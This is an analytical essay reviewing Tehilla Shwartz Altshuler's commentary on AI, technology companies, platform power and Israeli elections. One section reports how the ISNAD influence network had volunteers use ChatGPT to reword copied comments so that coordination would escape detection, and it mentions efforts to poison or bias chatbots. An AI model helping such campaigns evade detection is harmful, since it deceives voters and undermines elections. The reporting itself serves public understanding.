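# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler on artificial intelligence, technology companies and democracy

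## Career, outlets and first articles on technology policy, 2016 to 2019

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli scholar of law and technology who writes about how digital systems affect democratic politics and how governments should respond. She is a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research centre in Jerusalem founded in 1991, and heads its Democracy in the Digital Age Program. Observers of Israeli politics generally see the IDI as a left-leaning counterweight to the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative think tank. This is useful context for her op-eds, some of which criticize Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu by name.

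She trained in law. According to the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) profile *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, she took her doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and did postdoctoral work at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. In 2018 and 2019 she headed a team from government, industry, universities and civil society that drafted a new privacy protection law for Israel, and in 2023 she published a Hebrew book on regulating AI. She has also worked on journalism ethics for years. According to the IDI's page *Democracy in the Digital Age Program*, she wrote codes of ethics for Kan, the public broadcaster, and for the business newspaper Globes. Since 2023 she has overseen the ethics tribunal of Israel's Journalists' Association. She came to AI through work on newspapers, censorship and freedom of information, and in 2016 her bylines still gave her title as head of the IDI's Media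 Reform project.

She writes for different audiences. In Hebrew, she has contributed monthly since 2018 to TheMarker Magazine, a business publication, according to the conference organiser Cybertech Israel. She also writes for general readers in Haaretz, a liberal daily, and Ynet, a mass-market news site. In English, she writes for The Jerusalem Post and The Times of Israel, which have readers in Israel and a large readership abroad, and she has appeared on The Times of Israel's podcasts. She has also written for VentureBeat and TechCrunch, American sites for people who build or fund technology companies. What she writes depends on the outlet. She criticises Israeli officials in The Jerusalem Post and explains Israeli companies to foreigners in TechCrunch.

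### Against the claim that technology cannot be stopped

Her first general argument was against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt to it. In "Blinded by Technology?", a 2016 op-ed for The Jerusalem Post, she asked how long people would keep reciting the "mantra" that technology cannot be stopped, and when they would no longer allow "bad social engineering". Both questions come from the summary of the op-ed on the Israel Democracy Institute's list *Democracy and technology*.

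She developed the argument the same year in *The Prime Minister's Digital Literacy*, also for The Jerusalem Post. She used "digital illiteracy" to describe two opposite failings. The first is not understanding technology, often with panic. For example, a judge imposes a two-week gag order without realising that the information will be all over the internet within a day, or a politician opens a Facebook account and deletes every comment he dislikes. The second is worshipping technology, treating it as the goal of government and the cure for every problem. People who do this repeat that "there is no stopping technology" and never ask where it is going or who influences its direction.

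In her account, Netanyahu did both. He loved the word "cyber", set up a National Cyber Bureau with sweeping powers and promoted Beersheba as the country's cyber capital. Yet when foreign media broke the story of Prisoner X, a Mossad agent who had killed himself in an Israeli prison, he asked to meet the "editors' committee", a forum from the days when a government could keep a secret by talking to a few newspapers. He used Facebook and Twitter like television, to give speeches without taking questions. He proposed to protect privacy by widening the definition of wiretapping, while corporations were collecting terabytes of data on what people buy and how they vote. She ended by complaining that he never asked how technology could make government more open or connect voters more closely with the people they elect.

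This works well as an attack on Netanyahu but less well as an argument against determinism, because her best example supports the opposite view. The gag order fails because the judge cannot stop the technology. She also opposed the "Facebook Bill" of the same period, a plan for removing content from social networks, partly because she thought it did not fit the modern day. Her position is consistent only if she means something narrower than the slogan, which is that some old legal tools no longer work but the people who build, buy and regulate a technology still choose its direction. She came close to saying this in a later Jerusalem Post op-ed on medical data, *Protecting the world's most valuable commodity*, where she said she did not want to stop scientists from using advanced methods, only to keep innovation from moving "blindly, without proper checks and balances".

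She was equally sceptical of the optimistic view that the internet inevitably brings democracy. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, commentators emphasised President Erdoğan's FaceTime message to the public. In *Social Networks*, an op-ed for The Times of Israel, she pointed out that Turks saw the message because traditional television carried it, and that the plotters had neglected to block the broadcasts. She argued that social networks serve both sides of a conflict and push people toward extremes, and that their owners have designed them for posting rather than discussion. She attributed their limits partly to the algorithm and the commercial interests behind it. The op-ed shows her early thinking about platforms, which are online services such as Facebook or X (then Twitter) that carry and rank what their users post.

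One claim in that op-ed seems inconsistent with the rest of her work. She cited sociological studies to show that social networks are not tools for changing opinions, but in the article on Netanyahu she warned that companies could use their data to persuade people "of just about anything". Both claims could be true if strangers' arguments rarely persuade people but messages tailored to a person's profile often do. She did not make that distinction, and she offered no evidence that tailored messages are so persuasive.

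She remained open to technology in government. On 9 March 2017 The Jerusalem Post published her article *Time to make the leap to start-up government*. Its standfirst described leadership in e-government as one of Israel's most important challenges of the century.

### The Mobileye article of 2017

On 13 March 2017 the American chipmaker Intel announced that it would buy Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that makes camera-based driving systems, for about $15 billion. Shwartz Altshuler responded in VentureBeat with *The Mobileye Acquisition is Proof that AI Needs Guidelines*, which the IDI reprinted. She described the Israeli government's joy as "bordering on hysteria" and said it was already promising tax cuts from the deal, though nobody could say exactly how. She thought the real story was the relationship between government, society and technology. AI, she wrote, had begun with personal assistants,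 gone on to change medicine and law, and was now close to producing autonomous cars and weapons.

She wrote that decision-makers swing between "irrational fear" and euphoria. The fear is about what happens when robots take over, or when a driverless car must choose between its passenger and a child in the road. The euphoria comes with a belief that nobody can stop technology. She argued that both moods make it hard to deal with the real issues, and that officials usually notice a new technology too late. Her local example was the Ministry of Communications, which had put off standards for the Internet of Things (everyday devices with an internet connection) for years while it focused on taking over public broadcasting.

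She gave no argument for calling both fears irrational, and it is not obvious that both are. The question about the car's passenger and the child is lurid, but someone has to decide how to weigh one person's safety against another's, and that decision calls for the kind of public standard she went on to demand.

She proposed guidelines in four areas:

- The broad effects of AI on the economy, society and government, from transport to the fate of democracy in an era of "tailor-made, accurate forecasting systems".
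- State regulation of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from data. Here she listed competition, licensing, taxation, cybersecurity and quality assurance.
- Human rights and administrative law, the law that governs how officials make decisions. She wanted new standards for "smart systems", whether they replace the judgment of civil servants or monitor systems in the private sector.
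- Expertise inside government: an action plan for ministries, people who can analyse how AI and social values interact, and a dialogue across departments.

This is more an agenda than a set of guidelines, since she named no agency, statute or deadline. But she wrote it four years before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, and it was more useful to officials than much of the commentary on the deal. By comparison, the Jewish People Policy Institute's *Intel, Mobileye, and the Coming Technological Revolution* discussed the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution and their effects on the Jewish people.

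In the most substantial part, on administrative law, she discussed how Mobileye's technology works. She wrote that its autonomous systems rely on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from repeated exposure to driving videos to handle situations they have never encountered. She argued that because even the developers "cannot possibly know" where such learning will lead, the state must find ways to ensure transparency.

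Shwartz Altshuler's technical account is muddled because it applies reinforcement learning, which suits one part of autonomous driving, to the whole system. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. It has to act, usually in a simulator. A program that learns from driving footage is normally doing supervised learning: people mark the cars, lanes and pedestrians in many images, and the program adjusts until its answers match theirs. Mobileye's established business was camera-based driver assistance. *Eyes on the Road*, an analysis on the site of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, describes how the company used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and data crowdsourced from vehicles to sense and map the road. In a March 2017 talk, *The Convergence of Machine Learning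 and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving*, Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua divided the problem into sensing, planning and mapping. Reinforcement learning fits planning, such as deciding when to merge, and Mobileye's researchers were working on it for that purpose.

Her legal point still holds despite the mistake, because it applies to both methods. The programmers write the learning procedure and choose the data or the reward, but they don't write the rule that the system ends up following. That rule is spread across a huge number of numerical settings, and nobody can tell from them what the car will do at a junction it has never seen. When a civil servant refuses a permit, the citizen can ask for reasons and challenge them in court, but when a learned system makes the decision, there may be no reasons that anyone can state.

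"Cannot possibly know" is too strong, though. Developers can test a system over millions of kilometres and measure how often it fails, and they can put fixed rules around the learned part, so that the car brakes regardless of the network's output. It is also unclear what "transparency" would consist of. If developers cannot predict the behaviour, publishing the code will not help much. Test results, logs of decisions and outside audits might, but she did not choose among them.

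She also didn't address whose guidelines would count. In September 2017 Shashua told a conference in Tel Aviv that Mobileye needed Intel in order to be heard by American regulators, as Hadar (2017) reported in *Intel's Lobbying Power Essential for Driverless Car Push, Says Mobileye CEO*. Mobileye had by then published its own roadmap for reducing road deaths, written for regulators. Israel could set its own standards for driverless cars, but the company was already looking to a much larger market, with Intel, its much larger owner, to represent it.

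### Ethics and the security industry, 2019

The Mobileye article ended with a wish that Israel, the "startup nation", would also become a "startup society". Two years later, she was more critical of startups in *The Crossroads between Ethics and Technology*, published in TechCrunch on 6 August 2019. The article opens with an imaginary Israeli company that sells deepfakes, synthetic videos that pass for recordings of real people. The company has one department for corporations and another for governments and politicians. Its staff are veterans of elite intelligence units, and its board includes former heads of the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic security services.

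She then turned to real firms. She summarised press reports that the private intelligence company Black Cube had worked for foreign governments against their political opponents and had harassed women who complained of sexual violence. NSO sold Pegasus, software that turns a phone into a spying device. She also included Glassbox, an odd fit because its product records how customers use websites and apps. In her view, all these companies made their money from skills and technology that came from the Israeli security establishment.

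She saw two resulting problems, ethics and secrecy. Technology does not inherently serve good ends, and in many fields no law governs what a company may do, so the people who build and sell the product have to ask the ethical questions themselves. She had directed the same argument at a prime minister in 2016 and now directed it at engineers and investors. On secrecy, firms close to the security services avoid questions under the Freedom of Information Law and can even turn to the military censor, so the public cannot learn which technologies the state allows companies to sell, to whom, or who decides whether a sale serves the national interest.

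She was much better on export approvals than on ethics. A parliament could force officials to answer her questions about the approvals. On ethics, she asked for "extensive discussions" and a "strong moral compass" for the next generation. But she had just said that Black Cube's problem was not lawbreaking, and had described people who sell spyware to dictators out of greed. It is hard to see how discussions would change their behavior. Oddly, the 2017 article had proposed a larger role for the state, including licensing and quality assurance.

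### Elections and generated content before 2020

The two articles on Mobileye and on ethics barely mention elections. The first refers to democracy in half a sentence about forecasting systems, and the second mentions politicians as customers. She took the subject up properly in another 2019 TechCrunch article, *Privacy in a Digital World*, written around the time of her work on the privacy bill. She argued that privacy as control over one's own data is "utter fiction", because nobody reads the terms of use or can foresee what a company will later do with the data. She also defended the older right to be left alone, against sensors and talking assistants that people treat as companions. Her main concern was the "autonomy trap", in which companies combine one person's data with everyone else's, use machine learning to build a psychological profile, and then steer that person's choices.

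Shwartz Altshuler wrote that shopping recommendations and political persuasion use the same techniques. As proof, she cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over the use of personal data in election campaigns. The scandal showed that campaigns would buy profiles built from such data, but there is little evidence that the profiles changed many votes.

The AI in all these articles sorts, predicts and drives, but does not yet write or draw for the general public. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, reached a mass audience only in 2022, with image generators and then ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, or AI that learns to produce language from large amounts of text. In her 2019 article, deepfakes come from a specialist firm that employs intelligence veterans, so appealing to those veterans' consciences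 could seem like a remedy. Her election proposals from that year are similarly limited. She wanted the law to specify which personal data a campaign may not exploit and to ban overly manipulative persuasion techniques. The first rule would not stop a campaign from sending the same forged recording to every voter, and she did not say whether the second would.

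## The power of technology companies

Shwartz Altshuler's articles on the power of technology companies all concern whether private companies or governments should set the rules for public speech and for the digital services that a modern state depends on. In 2016 she worried more about what the Israeli state might do to public speech online than about what Facebook was already doing to it. By 2023 she was asking Europe and the United States to join forces against the companies.

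### The "Facebook Bill"

The bill would have let officials of the State Attorney's Office ask an administrative court to order a social network or search engine to remove a post if the officials thought the post was a crime and endangered a person or the public. The court could have ruled without hearing the other side, and the officials would not have needed the kind of evidence that a criminal trial requires. The Justice Ministry pointed to a wave of stabbings that it said social media had inspired.

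In *The 'Facebook Bill'*, a policy statement she wrote for a committee of ministers in 2016, Shwartz Altshuler predicted "disproportionate censorship" and said that no other democracy had such a law. A comparative report she later wrote with Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz reached the same conclusion, according to the IDI's press release *Proposed Facebook Bill*. In The Jerusalem Post, she accepted some limits on speech to fight terrorism, but objected that the bill covered every criminal offence and applied even when the police could find the author in Israel and prosecute him.

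She also complained that the companies' algorithms skewed the flow of information to suit the companies' own needs, and that the companies enforced their rules without enough explanation. She wanted more transparency about what makes a post go viral and what the companies remove. To counter incitement, racism and bullying, she recommended education. People type things to a machine that they would never say to someone's face, she reasoned, and legislation could not deal with a psychological effect. This argument is weak, because plenty of laws restrain impulses that education has failed to cure. She later dropped it herself.

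Netanyahu eventually agreed to reconsider the bill. In *The Facebook Bill Must Be Amended*, the IDI asked for a version limited to the original purpose of fighting terrorism. Israel365 News reported in *Facebook law put on hold* that Shwartz Altshuler and Asaf Wiener of the Israel Internet Association had warned that a later version could still allow government censorship.

The state was already getting posts removed without the bill that Shwartz Altshuler opposed, which would at least have involved a judge. Human Rights Watch (2021) described how a Cyber Unit inside the State Attorney's Office asks platforms to take content down "voluntarily". Writing for Lawfare in 2022, the legal scholar Daphne Keller pointed out that this arrangement leaves out legislation to set the rules and courts to apply them.

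### Rules made by companies

In January 2021, Facebook and Twitter banned Donald Trump after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. In *Online platforms are making up free speech rules as they go*, Yuval Shany (2021), Shwartz Altshuler's colleague and then vice president of the IDI, wrote that the platforms now acted as "de facto governments" that make, interpret and enforce law. He asked whether their rules were precise, whether they gave reasons for their decisions, and whether people they banned could appeal. He did not propose that the state take over.

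*Facebook is toxic in Hebrew too*, an op-ed on the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI)'s list of publications, called on lawmakers to protect privacy, ban predatory marketing and make social media companies answer for the damage they cause in Israel. There was good reason to think that Facebook neglected Hebrew. In *Call for Action*, the Israel Internet Association complained that a simple Facebook search would find users whose name was "fake name" in Hebrew. In March 2022 the association and the IDI sent government committees a joint *Proposal for Social Networks Regulation in Israel*, which set out ways to curb offensive content and make the networks more transparent and accountable.

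Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter that spring. In *Elon Must*, for The Jerusalem Post, Shwartz Altshuler placed him in a line of media owners from William Randolph Hearst to Rupert Murdoch. She wrote that such men want fame, regulatory favours for their other businesses, and influence over public debate. Musk's other business was Tesla, whose self-driving cars needed regulatory changes that could be worth billions to him.

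Musk said that social media needed no "community standards" because national law was enough. Shwartz Altshuler called this "brazenly disingenuous". Twitter also operates in countries whose laws allow very little speech, and no state can keep up with everything people post. Her examples of this enforcement gap were sexual harassment, fake profiles, Holocaust denial, incitement to terror and anti-vaccine disinformation. Only some of these are enforcement problems. Incitement to terror is a crime that the police may be too slow to catch, but Holocaust denial and most false claims about vaccines are legal in the United States, so better enforcement there would not remove them. Someone has to decide whether to remove lawful speech, and in 2022 she seemed content to let the company do it, provided that one man did not decide alone.

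### Demands after October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, footage of the abuse of Israelis spread across social networks. Shwartz Altshuler described a state "pleading" with companies to take it down. In *The Path to Victory is Through Silicon Valley*, for Ynet, she argued that the largest companies now had some of the traits of sovereign states. Their terms of use worked like laws across borders, and Musk's Starlink satellites had kept Ukraine connected and might do the same for Gaza. She wanted Western aid to Israel and Ukraine to include a European-American alliance that would hold the companies to account through international conventions, counter-terrorism measures and channels for communicating in a crisis.

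Shwartz Altshuler called Trump's removal from social media a direct violation of state sovereignty, but the example doesn't fit, because losing his accounts didn't remove him from office or stop the American government from functioning. Starlink is a much better example, because a government at war may have no other network.

Early in 2024, on Facebook's twentieth birthday, she wrote in *What We Should Learn About Ourselves* that social media had proved several democratic assumptions false. One was the "marketplace of ideas", the theory behind free speech, which holds that people will find the truth if the regime does not censor them. But she also wrote that Facebook's algorithm picks posts that excite or annoy people and keep them engaged. A feed like that is hardly an open market, so its failures may be evidence against the ranking system rather than the theory.

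She applied this harsher view to antisemitism in *Digital Antisemitism*, which The Times of Israel published for Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2024. She argues that platforms enforce their rules poorly and that the rules miss typical antisemitic claims. In her account, algorithms then spread this material to more people, some of whom come to believe it, and some of those believers become hostile to Jews in person.

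There is good evidence that platforms enforce their rules poorly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found in 2021 that five large platforms had left up 84 percent of the antisemitic posts it examined, even though all had been flagged, according to Sapir, a Jewish journal. Shwartz Altshuler was less accurate about the rules themselves. She wrote that platforms forbid "Africans are stupid" but allow "Jews control the money of the world", and made nearly the same comparison in 2025. Facebook's rules had banned claims that Jews control the world since August 2020, though its moderators may well miss them. She also complained that people write "Zionist" where the rules forbid "Jew". Israel Hayom's *Meta bans posts targeting Zionists using antisemitic tropes* reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, later widened its rules to cover this.

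Shwartz Altshuler offered little evidence that what people read online leads them to act, beyond the fact that antisemitism had surged both online and offline since the attack. The war could have caused both increases. She would once have doubted this link herself, since in 2016 she cited studies to show that social networks do not change opinions.

Research from Germany gives her some support. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with many Facebook users. The link weakened during Facebook and internet outages, which suggests that news events alone did not drive the attacks. In a later paper with Rafael Jiménez Durán, they found that after a German law forced large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly, attacks on refugees fell slightly in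 the towns most exposed to far-right content, compared with other towns. Her causal claim is therefore plausible, and moderation probably prevents some violence. But these studies are about refugees in one country, and the law's effect was small, so they do not justify treating weak moderation as the main cause of attacks on Jews during a war.

Stricter moderation can also harm users. Douek (2021) argued in *Governing Online Speech* that platforms of this scale will always make mistakes, so the choice is how many to accept and of which kind. Many of these mistakes have affected Palestinians. Human Rights Watch documented Facebook's removal of posts about rights abuses, and Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to investigate. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, partly because it had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.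 This supports the complaint about Hebrew, but a general demand for more enforcement could make the Arabic problem worse, a risk Shwartz Altshuler did not discuss in the op-ed.

By 2025 she was placing more of the blame on the design of platforms. In *Jews as the Canary in the AI Coalmine* she coined the term "feature-based antisemitism" for hatred that spreads because of how platforms work, and warned that AI would automate it. Later that year, in *Antisemitism is no longer just an ideology*, published by The Forward, an American Jewish outlet, she described how people profit from antisemitism. A Temple University student, suspended after an antisemitic incident in a bar, went on the podcast of a Holocaust denier, who gave him $100,000 in a cryptocurrency the host had launched. Sympathisers sent the student more money through a crowdfunding site. She wanted regulators to act against the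 payment systems and technologies that turn hate into income, and said education alone could not compete with them.

The incident shows that people can make money from hatred, but not how often or how much. A token is worth $100,000 only if someone will buy it at that price. Regulating the money also doesn't avoid the argument over speech. Some of the donations were for legal fees, and a regulator who blocked them would have to decide which opinions disqualify a person from raising money for a lawyer.

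### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, from some of its cloud storage and AI services. In August the Guardian and its Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says the reporters traced the project to 2022 and found that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. The unit wanted to analyse millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and its own servers could not hold them. The reporters also said the army used the recordings to plan attacks and arrests.

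Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company does not allow mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An earlier Microsoft review, in May, had found no breach. This time the company said it had evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, although Smith said it does not open customers' content in such investigations, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Microsoft continued to sell other products to Israel's Defense Ministry.

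In *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, Shwartz Altshuler warned that foreign technology companies could shut down systems Israel depends on. A company that can cut off intelligence analysis, she wrote, could also disable software that armies use for targeting and logistics, and then civilian systems such as border control or the app that warns of missiles. She argued that Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud project, would not remove this danger because Google and Amazon run it. Even if the servers are in Petah Tikva, the companies' rules on acceptable use still apply.

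Shwartz Altshuler's general point about dependence is sound. Sukumar (2025), in *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, is similarly sceptical of the "sovereign" clouds that Microsoft, Amazon and Google now offer European governments. But Shwartz Altshuler overstated what had happened when she wrote that a button in Redmond had "dimmed the lights in a Tel Aviv data room". Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data beforehand and lost no operational capability, and Privacy International's *Big Tech's bind with military and intelligence agencies* added that the data had apparently moved to Amazon. The Guardian also weakened her argument about Nimbus a month later, when it reported that the contracts forbid Google and Amazon to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. If so, Israel already has, on paper, the "ironclad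 contractual guarantees" she asked for, though a company could still break the contract and leave Israel to sue.

She left the ethics of the surveillance for "a different article", which is a serious omission because whether Microsoft abused its power depends largely on what it was refusing to support. Microsoft had objected to the bulk recording of civilians, but she wrote as if a provider might decide that signals intelligence itself violates human rights.

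Yotam Berger, a former Haaretz correspondent in the West Bank, defended Microsoft's role. He argued that Unit 8200 had strong reason to spy more widely after failing to foresee the October attack, and that courts tend to defer to the army on security. A supplier that can refuse may then be one of the few outside checks left. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the cut-off "an important first step". Israeli critics replied that Microsoft had given in to activists, and Globes warned that the army could miss calls about planned attacks. Berger also worried about where a company would draw the line, and whether it might one day object to an army using Word or Excel.

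On the facts reported, Microsoft was right to enforce its terms, but a company that answers to shareholders is poorly suited to protecting Palestinians' privacy permanently. If the data did move to Amazon, Microsoft's check on its use failed within weeks. Shwartz Altshuler came closer to a workable answer in *Flying Out of Microsoft's Cloud*, written while Microsoft was still investigating. She called cloud companies "de facto regulators of states" and noted that Amazon had already dropped WikiLeaks, the spyware maker NSO and the social network Parler. She recommended independent infrastructure, and cloud contracts that provide transparency and a right of appeal. Above all, she wanted Israel to build human rights into its security policy, which would give suppliers less reason to leave.

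### Meta's settlement and the question of consistency

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by American states over harm to children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which still needed court approval. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would also hide like counts from these users, silence their notifications during school hours and offer them a feed without personalised recommendations. An independent auditor would check compliance.

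Shwartz Altshuler responded in The Times of Israel with *Meta Agreed to Protect America's Children. Who Will Protect Israel's?*. She thought the decision to regulate the product's design mattered more than the money. In Israel, arguments about online safety rarely move beyond terrorism and political speech, and endless scrolling and constant alerts get little scrutiny. She wanted the next Knesset to make platforms assess the risks to children, set safer defaults and show that their protections work in Hebrew and Arabic.

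She conceded that a settlement is not a ruling that addictive design breaks the law, but American courts had gone some way towards one. Earlier that month, a New Mexico judge had found that Meta created a "public nuisance" and ordered it to pay $567 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. The settlement's terms also may not change the design enough. The time limit still allows two hours of the same feed, and the feed without personalisation is only an option. Teenagers may put the phone down at the limit and still crave more, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

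This op-ed is also the best answer to the charge that she opposed censorship in 2016 and demanded it later. On this reading, she objected to secret hearings, weak evidence and a law that reached far beyond terrorism, but never said that platforms should be free of regulation. Even then she asked for transparency about removals and virality, and the 2022 proposal and the 2026 op-ed both put public duties on companies. A legislature can require audits, appeals and safer defaults without letting an official decide which posts to remove.

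The answer covers much of her work but not all of it. In 2024 she wanted platforms to act against antisemitic claims that are lawful in many countries. Governments that press companies to do this get the removals that the Facebook Bill would have given them, without persuading a court. She has also never explained why she treated online hatred as a matter for education in her Facebook Bill op-ed but for "regulation, not education" in 2025. She wanted companies to enforce their terms strictly against antisemites, yet treated enforcement against Unit 8200 as a threat to sovereignty. The appeal process she proposed for cloud contracts would help here if she extended it to ordinary users, including Palestinians whose posts Meta deletes.

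Limits on notifications and endless feeds avoid most of this difficulty, because nobody has to decide which opinions a teenager may read. She has not yet said what similar rules for adults would look like, and in the 2026 op-ed she leaves them for "another day".

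## AI-generated deception and elections

Shwartz Altshuler's early articles on online campaigning were about personal data. In those campaigns, people wrote the messages and software chose who received them. In *Defending Israeli Elections Against the Digital Onslaught*, published by the Israel Democracy Institute around the time of the 2019 elections, she warned that "computational politics" was upsetting the legal balance between fair elections and free expression in campaigns. She called for limits on personal data and more transparency.

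Shwartz Altshuler (2021) also proposed letting the chair of the Central Elections Committee, the judge who oversees Israeli campaigns, stop propaganda that broke laws other than the election statutes. The chair could do so in exceptional cases that severely threatened a free and fair vote. In March 2026, by which time software could also write campaign messages, she returned to voters' privacy in *The Algorithmic Campaign*, a Hebrew study with Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz.

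### The ISNAD network

She first described that change in detail in a 2024 Ynet article, *When the 'keyboard Mujahideen' discovered AI*. It drew on research she took part in on an influence network, a group of accounts that hide their origin and coordination to sway public opinion. A former Egyptian official with links to the Muslim Brotherhood ran the network from Turkey. It was based on a Telegram channel called ISNAD – Palestine, which had more than 12,000 members, and relied on Arabic-speaking volunteers from many countries. The volunteers began in October 2023 and turned to Israel's internal quarrels that December. Posing as Israelis on Twitter, they created hashtags designed to trend and posted thousands of tweets and comments a day in Hebrew.

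Most of the volunteers struggled with Hebrew. Israelis often recognise Iranian networks, for example, by their clumsy Hebrew. The organisers first had volunteers copy comments by real Israelis and repeat them from the fake accounts. But identical text on many accounts is one of the best signs of coordination, so the organisers later told volunteers to have ChatGPT reword the comments. One volunteer, whom Shwartz Altshuler names as Mohammad R'azi, also built a ChatGPT add-on called "Emoji to Hebrew Translator", which turned an emoji or an English word for an emotion into a well-phrased Hebrew sentence to paste into a post.

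Shwartz Altshuler thought fluent text mattered more than deepfakes. The organisers did not ask volunteers to post AI-generated images, because people could spot them too easily. Poor Hebrew had exposed earlier networks, but fluent text removed that clue, and varied wording made the coordination harder for software to detect.

The article is among her best on AI because it reports what particular people did with particular tools. It shows that the network had become harder to detect, but not whether it had any influence, because it doesn't report how many Israelis read or believed the posts. Her point about images soon became outdated. The Times of Israel's *'Be suspicious of all the content on your feed'* quotes a later paper on wartime disinformation that attributed 41 percent of the false visuals to AI. By 2026 Shwartz Altshuler herself was saying that the old signs of an AI image, such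 as a sixth finger, were disappearing.

She wanted the law to impose duties on the companies that make AI models, the developers who build applications on them, social networks, and the people who run the campaigns, whether mercenaries, volunteers or candidates. She dismissed voluntary promises and "ethical guidelines" as inadequate. These groups differ greatly in how much misuse they can detect. She called R'azi's translator "completely innocent" as an application, and OpenAI could hardly tell it from a tool for language students. She also expected malicious users to move to open-source models if companies restricted their products. A social network can at least watch how a group of accounts behaves, whichever model produced the posts. The organisers knew what they were doing, but they were in Turkey, where an Israeli statute would have little effect.

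### The warnings before the 2026 election

Israel voted on 27 October 2026, for the first time since generative AI came into wide use. In December 2025, Shwartz Altshuler predicted that campaigns would "do what they want", because neither the law nor earlier rulings mentioned most of the new tools. In *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election* (Jewish Insider, 2025), she said a prominent Israeli strategist had told her that campaigns try to win first and find out afterwards whether their methods were legal.

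She set out the full argument in a Times of Israel op-ed, *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*. It opens with three imagined deceptions: a voice message from an acquaintance about violence at the polling stations, a video in which the head of the Elections Committee postpones the vote, and footage of hackers changing the results. All three concern whether people vote and whether they accept the result, which she thinks matter as much to modern campaigns as persuasion.

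The op-ed warns that AI can flood the public with versions of one message and tailor a message to one person's fears or hopes. Israelis also ask chatbots for facts and opinions, which makes the chatbot a kind of political consultant. She wrote that a race was already under way to "poison, bias, or exploit" these systems. The op-ed also describes the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing true evidence as an AI fabrication.

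She complained that nobody had defined election interference for the digital age. Section 122 of the Knesset Elections Law still prohibits influencing voters with curses, ostracism, boycotts and amulets. She asked what the 2026 equivalent of amulets was but did not answer. She could have proposed a ban on knowingly false statements about when, where or whether people can vote, which would have covered two of her three opening examples. She could also have repeated her 2021 proposal for the committee's chair.

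She raised the same concerns on The Times of Israel's *What Matters Now* podcast. The episode, *How AI is poisoning the information well*, covered the flooding of public debate with noise, the growing use of chatbots in place of search engines, and the ways bad actors can corrupt the information chatbots draw on. She also said that efforts to delegitimise the election's results had already begun.

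### Chatbots, tailored messages and votes

The best evidence for any of these dangers concerns chatbots. Ynetnews' *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* reported on two sets of experiments, published in Nature and Science in December 2025. For the Nature paper, researchers randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 vote. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of television advertisements in earlier elections. The chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

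The Science experiments involved about 77,000 people in Britain and more than 700 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what made it persuasive. Using many facts and pieces of evidence made the models much more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

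These results support Shwartz Altshuler's views on chatbots but count against her views on personalisation. She had warned since 2016 that messages tailored to a person's profile could be extraordinarily powerful, and she added in the 2026 op-ed that machines can infer emotions from a face. In the experiments, a chatbot was nearly as persuasive with a good general argument as with a personalised one.

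However, the experiments do not show that chatbots change elections. Participants agreed to talk to a program instructed to persuade them, and the researchers measured what they said afterwards, not how they voted. JNS reported that the Israel Internet Association surveyed 1,005 internet users before the Israeli election, and about a quarter intended to use AI to decide how to vote or were considering it. Most of them would presumably ask an ordinary chatbot, which has no instructions to favour a party. It could still mislead them with outdated or invented information, as the association warned. Deliberate bias would require someone to corrupt the chatbot or its sources, and Shwartz Altshuler's op-ed gives no example of this.

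The evidence for her fear of the liar's dividend is weaker. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal "misinformation" won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had seen it on video. Fake video has become much more convincing since the researchers collected their data, so real video may be becoming less effective against such denials.

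Some researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false content was already plentiful and that a small minority who seek it out consume most of it, so producing more would change little. Better fakes may not matter much either, since an old photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. The 2024 American election gave this view some support. PolitiFact found that year that people spreading misinformation had mostly relied on traditional techniques.

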